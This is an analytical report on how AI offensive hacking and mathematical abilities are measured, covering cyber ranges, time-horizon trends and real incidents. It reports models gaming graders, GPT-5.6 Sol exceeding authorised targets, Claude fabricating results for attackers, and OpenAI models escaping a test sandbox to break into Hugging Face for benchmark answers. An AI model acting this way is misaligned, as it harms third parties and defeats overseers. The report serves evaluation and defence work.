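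That limit was 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI keeps it low to compare new models with old ones, and because without it the models solve too many tasks for AISI to estimate how long a task they can handle. In other work, AISI found evidence that the usual limits on tokens and steps now understate what models can do in hacking tests.

These results are strong evidence that a model can do a full day of an expert's work when that work is a self-contained puzzle. But AISI has only a few human timings for the six longest tasks, so the human comparison is weakest where the models' results are most impressive. Other experts might be faster or slower than the ones AISI timed, and completion times also don't show how many experts would give up. AISI adds that models easily complete some tasks that people find hard, but struggle with some that people do quickly.

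### Amateurs with chatbots, and an agent by itself

RAND researchers gave people and AI the same challenges. The participants in their first study included novices and more technical users, some with a background in computer security. They had eight hours to work on a set of capture-the-flag hacking challenges, with help available from the leading chatbots of August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and the participants almost never solved the harder challenges.

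In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, using models publicly available in April 2026. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers put no real knowledge of hacking into their instructions and intervened only a little, when a process got stuck.

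The later study used newer models and tested an agent that could carry out the work itself. The chatbot in the earlier study could only advise people, who might misunderstand the advice or make mistakes in following it. The comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes. It also can't show that the agent outperforms experts, since most participants were not experts. It does show that a person who can install the agent may now do things that fairly technical people could not do with a chatbot the year before. For anyone worried about the number of potential attackers, this matters more than whether AI can beat the best hackers.

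One of the agent's results may overstate its ability. The researchers saw a model use progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved it time and money. This is a flaw in the test, because each model should start on a fresh copy of the target. But Sperisen and colleagues treat it as a finding about security, since an agent might similarly exploit a break-in that an organisation had only partly cleaned up.

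### Small networks with a planted route

Capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs) leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began by adapting public challenges, but moved on to building its own cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that CTFs were too simple and unrealistic, and poorly represented the monitoring that defenders use. Public challenges also carry a risk of contamination, because models may have seen them in training.

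*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* presents AISI's first two ranges. The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs machinery in a factory or power station. AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each time it multiplied the token budget by the same factor, the models completed roughly the same number of additional steps, and these gains did not level off at any budget AISI tested.

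Counting steps can overstate an AI system's progress, because the later steps take longer. The best run in that study completed 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, or more than two-thirds, but those 22 would take an expert only about six of the roughly 14 hours needed for all 32.

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps of the attack. Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, was sceptical of the excitement that followed. Bowley found that Mythos was roughly on the existing trend on CTFs, and that its predecessor, Opus 4.6, was not far behind it on the range. But Bowley considered the full attack the more significant result, because it required a long sequence of actions and not just a single flaw. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 14 hours.

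AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

Ten attempts are too few to rank these models. Two equally good models would differ by as much as six successes to three roughly one time in four by chance. The same applies to the two versions of Mythos Preview, since the older one completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, according to gentic.news. AISI concludes that a model can improve notably between releases. The result on Cooling Tower makes that more believable, but the scores on The Last Ones alone would not establish it.

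The networks in both ranges were small and undefended, and the attacker started with access to them. That is a serious objection to using the results to predict success against a bank, but it matters less for a small company whose network nobody is watching.

In October 2026, Booz Allen tested AI models on physical equipment in an isolated laboratory for industrial systems. The models met every objective in eight scenarios and moved equipment within minutes, according to Townsend (2026) in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*. Starting just inside the network's outer defences, they reached the network that controlled the machinery in just over 16 minutes. The speed is striking, but Booz Allen sells protection against such attacks, and the result is hard to interpret without knowing how long a skilled person would take in the same laboratory.

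### Zero Energy, a network with no planted route

*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) covers AISI's harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building the range with the help of SpecterOps, a security firm, and did not plant an attack route in it. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security, reviewed the design. AISI told the models only their objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research department's systems.

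GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and a fault in AISI's infrastructure cut the twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time, though AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

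GPT-6.2 Astra was also much cheaper and faster than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for the older model, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The median run used 73.1 million tokens, nearly 30 times the limit AISI sets for its self-contained tasks. The best of the 12 runs, which headlines focused on, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

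AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer", according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The models also worked in a way that was new to AISI's ranges. They formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argues that progress in frontier AI changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

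The models' success was very unlikely to be luck. If a model's true success rate is *p*, its chance of succeeding 12 times out of 12 is *p*¹², which equals 5% when *p* is about 0.78. A model with a true success rate below 78% would therefore have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect record. This 78% is called the one-sided 95% lower bound on the success rate. For GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes out of 11, the bound is 76%, or 66% if the interrupted run is counted as a failure.

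But the calculation applies only to this network, and one network is too small a sample to estimate what share of well-secured networks these models could break into. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, though anything that made this network easier to attack would have helped in every run.

A mistake in the set-up gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but AISI says they effectively began like an attacker who already has a foothold in the network. The result is therefore much better evidence that models can move through a secured network than that they can get into one from outside. AISI plans to test the two abilities separately in the next version of the test.

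The network was also easier to attack than a real network with similar security. Automated security software protected the computers, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them. A security team would have had more than 15 hours to notice a typical run. Zorz says that AISI had also turned off a Windows protection that worked badly in the simulation, and that the systems lacked the latest security updates. Their most recent updates dated from before September, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on 10–13 November.

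The effect of other simplifications is harder to judge. The network was small, with no cloud services, no employees and none of the forgotten old systems that most companies have. A real network would give an attacker more to search through, but also more weak points and people to deceive. The models also had no internet access, which a human attacker would normally have. AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because a bigger budget, better scaffolding or guidance from a person might have improved them.

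That phrase reasonably describes what the models can do in this simulation, but it would be a mistake to apply it to attacks on real companies. An active defence could reduce the success rate by more than a larger budget raised it. AISI also ran these tests without the models' safeguards.

There is some evidence about how the models would cope with a defender. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol three groups of short challenges:

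| Type of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* thus found almost no improvement in the ability that Zero Energy tested least. Irregular also reports no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets", although it judged that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. This does not necessarily conflict with the results from Zero Energy, which AISI also describes as hardened, because the targets were different and testers have no common definition of a hardened system. A network can follow good security practice and still have flaws that a harder target lacks.

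### OpenAI's own tests of Astra

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and rated it "Critical", the highest level in the company's own policy. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write working exploits for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI accepts that the benchmark is saturated.

OpenAI also suspected contamination, since people may publish exploits for known vulnerabilities. It therefore built a new test set from 20 serious flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser, that became public between June and August 2026. Astra exploited these flaws to run its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and used far fewer tokens. In the process, it discovered and used two zero-days, which OpenAI says it is reporting to the software's maintainers.

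According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 39.0% on the new set. The drop from 100% could mean that Astra had memorised some of the older flaws, or that the newer ones are harder to exploit. OpenAI could separate these explanations by testing a model that finished training before any of the flaws in either set became public. If that model also did much worse on the newer set, it would show that the newer flaws are harder. Both of Astra's scores are compatible with a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol.

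Models can still improve on the new set and on ExploitGym, a harder benchmark on which Astra scored 42.4%, according to noze. Tests of this kind also still separate weaker models from the strongest. TechInformed reports that on 41 tasks involving flaws in V8, the open-weight model Kimi K3 never ran its own code, while the strongest models in the comparison did so on about half.

Neither benchmark includes a human score. A browser specialist might score higher than 39%, or might spend weeks on each flaw. OpenAI comes closest to a comparison with people in assessments led by its experts, where Astra attacked a browser and an operating system with strong protections. It found previously unknown vulnerabilities in both and turned them into working attacks.

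Companies and independent researchers search major browsers constantly and can earn large rewards for what they find, so the browser flaws are unlikely to have survived only because nobody had looked. Finding them is therefore better evidence of expert-level skill than a perfect score on known flaws. But it doesn't show how often Astra failed, how much the experts directed it, or whether a human team would have found as much in the same time. Astra also had fewer restrictions in these tests than in ordinary use.

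### Where the human comparison comes from

The evidence about people is best for the easier tests:

| Test | AI result | Evidence about people |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's self-contained tasks | Mythos Preview solved the six longest every time | Measured times for over a third of the tasks, but few for the longest |
| RAND's challenges | An agent solved each in under an hour | Measured, but mostly with non-experts using 2025 chatbots |
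| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts | Estimate of 14 hours for an expert |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs | None |
| OpenAI's newer exploit tests | GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% | None |

Some news coverage of Zero Energy compared the model's five hours with the five months that people had spent on the range. Thesis9 points out that those people were building the network, not attacking it. The comparison therefore doesn't show how long a human attacker would need.

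Comparing costs is rougher but more useful. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted about as long as two working days and cost $168, less than a professional would normally charge for one. The model would be faster and much cheaper than an expert who needed a week to break into Zero Energy. It would be slower than an expert who could do it in an afternoon, but an attacker could run a hundred copies at once against a hundred such networks, and would struggle to hire a hundred experts.

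The claim that AI has surpassed the best hackers remains unproven, because none of these tests had the best hackers and AI attempt the same tasks. AISI could test the claim by hiring leading penetration testers, people who break into systems with the owner's permission, and giving them the same objective and starting point in Zero Energy as the models. Both the people and the models should also face a security team trying to stop them. Skilled people may still have an advantage against such a team, since GPT-6 Astra failed almost half of Irregular's challenges in avoiding detection.

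## How fast are these abilities growing, and how well can that be measured?

Percentage scores are a poor way to measure how fast AI is improving, because they depend on how hard the test is. METR, the evaluator that examined Anthropic's internal data, instead measures how long a human expert would need to do the tasks a model can complete, and calls this the model's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the method for software, and AISI and others have since applied it to hacking.

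### From timed experts to a trend

The method has five steps:

1. Testers collect tasks of very different lengths and time skilled people on them. If nobody has finished a task, the testers estimate the time, sometimes with an expert's help.
2. They run a model on each task several times and record how often it succeeds.
3. They fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length.
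4. They read off the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. This is the model's 50% or 80% time horizon.
5. They do the same for models released on different dates and fit an exponential trend to the horizons. The doubling time is the number of months in which the trend doubles.

Because of the logarithm, going from 10 to 20 minutes counts as the same amount of progress as going from 10 to 20 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for the curve:

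p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and the chance is one half. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

A hypothetical model with h = 180 minutes and β = 0.6 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person three hours, about 66% of the time on one-hour tasks, and 22% of the time on 24-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 180 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 18 minutes. If β were 1.2, the 50% horizon would be the same, but the 80% horizon would be about 57 minutes. A time horizon therefore means little without the success rate it refers to.

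The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work by itself. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks that take people the same time. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An attacker who can choose what to attempt may therefore succeed much more often than the model's average rate.

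### Doubling every few months

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon for hacking was doubling every eight months. Three months later it revised the figure to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when reasoning models emerged. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend implied, and AISI said it was unclear whether they marked a new, faster trend.

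Other researchers have found similar rates. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested models on 291 hacking tasks with the help of ten security professionals. An earlier study by Peters, from June 2025, estimated the doubling time at roughly five months.

| Skill | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Estimate by |
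|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3 times | METR |
| Software | Late 2024 to spring 2026 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times | AISI, from METR's data |
| Hacking | 2019 to early 2026 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times | Lyptus |
| Hacking | 2024 to early 2026 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times | Lyptus |
| Hacking | Up to mid-2025 | About 5 months | 5.3 times | Peters |
| Hacking | Up to November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times | AISI |
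| Hacking | Late 2024 to February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times | AISI |

Small differences in doubling time soon become large differences in ability. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. That task length would grow to about 45 minutes after a year if it doubled every eight months, and to about 94 minutes if it doubled every 4.7 months. After two years, it would be about two hours at the slower rate and more than nine hours at the faster one.

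The difference between the two growth rates matters for both main policy positions. If rival companies kept to the trend during a 90-day wait like the one Amodei proposes, their models' horizons would grow by about 30% at the slower rate and 56% at the faster one. A hospital that needs three years to replace its scanners would face attackers whose models have horizons about 23 times as long as today's at the slower rate, and about 200 times as long at the faster one.

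These are illustrations, and AISI describes its fitted curve as "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". That caution is warranted, since AISI's estimate fell by almost half in three months and the next two models departed from the revised trend.

*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that METR's horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing, because developers can multiply their spending on a training method quickly only while it is a small part of the budget. The argument is reasonable, but METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which suggests that the slowdown had not begun by then, at least at that company.

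The recent estimates for hacking and software are close, which makes a large error in either less likely. To check whether its trend depended on any single model, AISI recalculated it leaving out one model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But the studies share a method and test many of the same models, so the same errors could affect all of them.

Horizons from different studies do not form a reliable trend when combined. Peters found a 50% horizon of six minutes for the best models of mid-2025, and Lyptus found about three hours for models released in early 2026. Together, these results would imply a doubling time of less than two months, much shorter than either study found with its own tasks. Peters gave each model only one attempt per task and relied heavily on AI to help estimate human times, so at least part of the increase is probably due to the different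 methods.

### Errors in the level and errors in the trend

An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time. If the experts AISI timed were all half as fast as typical experts, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, and the estimated date at which models reach a given horizon would be off by one doubling time, or 4.7 months. Errors that affect new models more than old ones are more serious because they change the doubling time.

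#### Too few long tasks

AISI's estimates for the strongest models rest on only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so they give almost no information about the upper limit of its time horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports an enlarged set of 228 tasks, 31 of which take people at least eight hours, up from 14. Even so, by May 2026 METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

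Having only a few long tasks can make an estimate too high or too low, depending on whether those tasks happen to suit the model. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, and its confidence intervals often range from half to double the central estimate. Once models solve nearly all the tasks, further progress is hard to measure.

Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quotes Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which says tests "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that the public hacking benchmarks were "totally saturated" by late 2025. Armadin has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells attack simulations that it presents as more realistic, but AISI's results on its own tasks are consistent with it.

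#### Human times and the shape of the curve

Measurements of how long tasks take people are imprecise. METR found that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of its researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks listed as the longest tend to be ones whose length was overestimated, so a model that solves them looks more capable than it is. One rough correction would cut the strongest models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR cannot rule out a cut of anywhere from zero to 60%. The same errors lower 80% horizons, so the true values may be 20% higher.

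METR also thinks its human completion times are probably too long compared with ordinary work, because the people it hires are new to each project and an employee who already knows the software would be faster. The horizons therefore overstate the length of the tasks a model could do in that employee's job. METR averages only successful attempts, which may make the times too short, since the people who would have taken longest may have given up.

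The curve also introduces an error that can make a model's estimated 50% horizon fall when its results improve. METR took Claude Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. This happens because the formula allows for very few failures on easy tasks. When a model fails some of them anyway, the fitted curve becomes shallower, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks and the 80% point to shorter ones.

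When METR tried several other reasonable curves, the 50% horizon for recent models fell by up to 35% and the 80% horizon rose by up to 100%. The published 50% horizons of the strongest models are therefore probably too long, and their 80% horizons too short. This is some reason to think that AISI's 80% estimates for hacking are also too low, if the models it tested make similar mistakes on easy tasks.

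#### Token budgets

Limiting how many tokens a model can use biases estimates of its abilities down. When Lyptus raised GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million to ten million tokens, its 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That increase equals ten months of progress at Lyptus's recent doubling time.

AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens has a similar effect. AISI reports that recent models benefit more than earlier ones from larger token budgets, so a fixed limit understates both the current level of these abilities and how fast they are growing.

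The right budget depends on the attacker. A criminal trying thousands of small companies may not want to spend much on each, so a horizon measured with a low budget may be realistic. A state that wants one secret can spend far more.

#### Contamination

If a model has seen the tasks or their solutions in training, its measured horizon will be too long. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private, so it can check whether models do better on the public ones. Leaving out the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by only 5–10% for most models, but it shortened Claude Opus 4.6's from almost 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes.

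METR traced this suspicious-looking difference almost entirely to a few AI research tasks that involve making something run faster or score better. Opus 4.6 is generally strong at such tasks, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public ones. METR concludes that the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. That seems likelier than training on the public tasks, though METR relies partly on Anthropic's word.

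Contamination and saturation together can also hide progress. ExploitBench uses older software flaws that may have appeared in models' training data. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it, about 1.3 times GPT-5.6 Sol's 78.5%. OpenAI reports that on its newer set of flaws, Astra scored 39.0%, about seven times Sol's 5.5%.

#### Cheating

Models sometimes get credit for a task without doing it, for instance by tampering with the program that grades them. If testers miss this, they overestimate the model's horizon. METR uses AI models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several people then review each flagged run before METR settles the score. Testers who count every run with cheating as a failure may underestimate the horizon, since the model might have solved the task honestly if it had not found a shortcut.

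Cheating could distort the trend if some models do it much more often than others. For example, if testers overlooked cheating by an older model and its successor did not cheat, they would underestimate the improvement. Rates of related misbehaviour do vary widely. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible hacking task would go beyond the target it was authorised to attack. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI also reports failure rates of 2.4% for Astra, 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 22.0% for Sol on computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour.

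#### Very reliable models and very long tasks

A 50% success rate may be enough for a criminal who can try again, but not for a hospital that wants AI to repair its systems unsupervised. A 99% horizon would be more useful to the hospital. METR (2026) estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. Almost all of the tasks would also need to be free of faults. If mistakes in the test made 2% of them impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would appear to be zero.

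METR also warns against speculating about horizons of months or years. Its tasks are self-contained, but most projects that take people months require working with others. A model could therefore have a very long horizon on METR's kind of task and still be unable to do a typical three-month project.

### Mathematics after the contests

The time-horizon method is hard to apply to research mathematics because you cannot time experts on a problem no expert has solved. Epoch AI instead tracks progress using unsolved problems and problems much harder than those in contests.

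Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath consists of original problems whose answers a program can check. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The top level, Tier 4, has 43 problems, of which Epoch AI keeps 41 private. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, and a few months later Claude Fable 5 scored 88%. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September, equivalent to 40 of the 41 private problems. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* lists GPT-6.1 Sol at 100% in a test that Epoch AI ran later that month. In less than a year, the top scores became too high for Tier 4 to measure much further progress.

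Part of that rise may come from corrections to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven. If each error made the official answer wrong, even a perfect solver would have scored only 62% before the update. Scores from before and after the update are therefore not directly comparable, but the errors alone cannot explain a rise from below 10% to 100%.

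OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems, so its models' scores call for some caution. Anthropic has no such access, but its model still reached 88%.

Checking only the final answer also doesn't show how a model reached it. A reader's comment on Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* points to a case where finding a 2011 preprint provided a shortcut to a Tier 4 problem. Searching the literature is a useful research skill, but not the one the problem's author meant to test.

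#### Open problems with answers a computer can check

An open problem cannot be contaminated in the usual way, because no complete solution exists for a model to memorise. Epoch AI's list of such problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems, had 50 entries in July 2026. Each requires a specific mathematical object or method, and a custom program checks whether a proposed answer works.

According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, the format excludes very many important questions, AI may be especially good at the kind that remains, and probably 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution that the programs could confirm. Epoch AI retires each problem once someone has solved it, so it doesn't publish percentage scores. The list can show that AI has solved something new, but it is much less useful for measuring how fast AI is improving.

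It is also hard to decide whether a human or an AI solved a problem. In August 2026 Epoch AI marked one algebra problem as solved by humans because the team could not separate its own reasoning from the AI's. *FrontierMath* records that Epoch AI introduced the label "human + AI" in September for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI but that AI did not solve by itself. Epoch AI suggests counting these as AI solutions in studies that need a simple division between human and AI. A change like this can make progress look faster even if the models have not changed.

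#### Sixty-eight Erdős problems

When AI companies announce mathematical results, they usually leave out how many problems they tried, what each attempt cost and how much mathematicians helped. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tries to fix this by testing models on 68 open problems that Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who helped explain the May geometry proof, chose them before the tests as the most interesting and apparently difficult ones. A human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a good journal. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with at most $300 and 72 hours, and must write a proof or disproof that a Lean-based checker accepts.

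GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none. At $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate, each solution costs roughly $10,000. That is cheap for a significant result, but the model is still far from solving every problem mathematicians give it.

Epoch AI then tried again with larger budgets and different set-ups. These attempts used more than $220,000 of computing and raised Astra's total to five solved problems. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four attempts, but 172 attempts at 56 others all failed. As with GPT-5 on software tasks, success depended much more on the problem than on luck. Repeating the attempts would probably solve few of the remaining problems, though much larger budgets might solve more.

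These scores probably understate mathematical ability, because a model may find a correct argument and then fail to write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the geometry proof from May as an example. The ordinary version was 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of an established theorem that Lean's library did not yet contain.

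By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). That count includes solutions by anyone, with any budget. Many were among the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month, which may have cost far more than $300 per problem, so the results do not show a rise from 3% to 25% in two months.

The published solutions will eventually enter training data. Epoch AI can then leave out the solved problems and compare all models on the rest. The remaining problems are probably harder, so a better model could get a lower percentage on them than an older model got on the full list. But Astra solved none of them in its official run, so if a new model solved any under the same limits, that would be clear evidence of progress.

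#### How many mathematicians use AI

Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. In August, 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of the increase may come from authors becoming more open about their use of AI, while others may still not mention it.

This measures adoption as well as ability, so it is relevant to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that people and organisations are slow to change how they work. Mathematicians seem to have changed quickly, but they can try a new model without the new equipment or regulator's approval that a hospital often needs.

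## Do test results show what happens in real attacks?

Tests are fairly good evidence that AI agents can break into real systems, but a poor guide to how often attackers will succeed or how much harm attacks will do. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into a company that was monitoring its own network, so the ability extends beyond simulations. But the criminals and spies Anthropic has studied mostly used AI for simpler work than the hardest tests measure, and real attackers face risks that tests leave out.

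### What tests leave out

According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, no security team was watching AISI's cyber range Zero Energy, so the results don't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause harm in a live network.

A hypothetical example shows how much alarms could reduce an agent's chance of success. Suppose each attempt to break into a company has a 5% chance of success. If nobody is watching, the agent can keep trying until it gets in. Now suppose each attempt also has a 10% chance of alerting defenders, who then shut the agent out for good. The agent's chance of getting in before it is shut out is 5/(5 + 10), or one in three.

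Whether those odds deter an attacker depends on what the attacker wants. A criminal who tries a thousand such companies would still break into about 330 of them, and may not care about the rest. A spy who wants one ministry's secrets has only one target, and getting caught may also expose other operations. Tests are therefore probably a better guide to the danger from indiscriminate crime than from careful espionage.

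Tests also stop once the model finds the flag or takes control of a system. A criminal still has to turn that access into money, and a spy has to find the few documents worth reading. If those steps remain slow, a large fall in the cost of breaking in may not cause an equally large rise in theft. But a real attacker can look for the weakest of many targets, while a tester usually gives the model one.

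### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. A few of the attacks succeeded. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that the group compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. The percentage is hard to interpret because those few decisions may have mattered more than thousands of routine steps. People also chose the targets.

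Claude sometimes made up results. It reported login details that didn't work and described public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its output. Capture-the-flag challenges don't measure this extra work, because a program immediately rejects false answers. Real attackers can test a password quickly, but they need longer to judge whether a document is valuable.

Models from late 2025 could complete only about half of AISI's apprentice-level tasks, but a few people used one of them to help break into government systems. A low score for a model working alone is therefore weak evidence that it is useless to a capable attacker.

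### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, on the hacking benchmark ExploitGym. The models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the benchmark's answers. OpenAI (2026) describes the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

*A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The campaign lasted about four and a half days, and the agents spent roughly two and a half of those inside Hugging Face's systems. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the actions failed, but an agent that can make thousands of attempts can succeed even if most of them don't work.

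The known damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI says the models also got into four accounts on four other services. Forlini quotes a Hugging Face employee who found that the agent simulated destructive commands to the company's cloud systems but never carried them out. The damage was therefore small partly because of what the models were trying to do, and a criminal with the same access might have done much more harm.

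Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a monitoring system that uses AI to pick out serious alerts. It then had AI agents analyse the attackers' log, which took hours instead of the usual days. OpenAI says that its own security team discovered the unusual activity. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) records that OpenAI did not identify the escape until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion. OpenAI realised that its models were responsible only on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

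This is the best available evidence on how an AI agent performs against a defender. The defender caught the agent, but only after about two and a half days, partly over a weekend. That is far longer than GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed on Zero Energy. An alarm helps only if someone acts on it before the attacker has finished. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that serious alerts reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

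Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* separates what the models did from what the surrounding system allowed. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' refusals and left its usual safeguards off, so the intrusion shows little about how the models behave for ordinary customers.

One successful intrusion also cannot show how often such attempts fail, but it was not the only one. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means. Some real systems are evidently much easier to get into than the hardest test networks.

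### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 thieves took $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, a large exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). In Binance's account, summarised in Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026), the thieves' months of preparation included fake job interviews and a tampered tool for software developers. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that they also compromised Binance's internal AI tools, which helped them reach the devices of engineers who worked on its cryptocurrency wallets. By 31 October Binance had replenished 98% of the affected assets.

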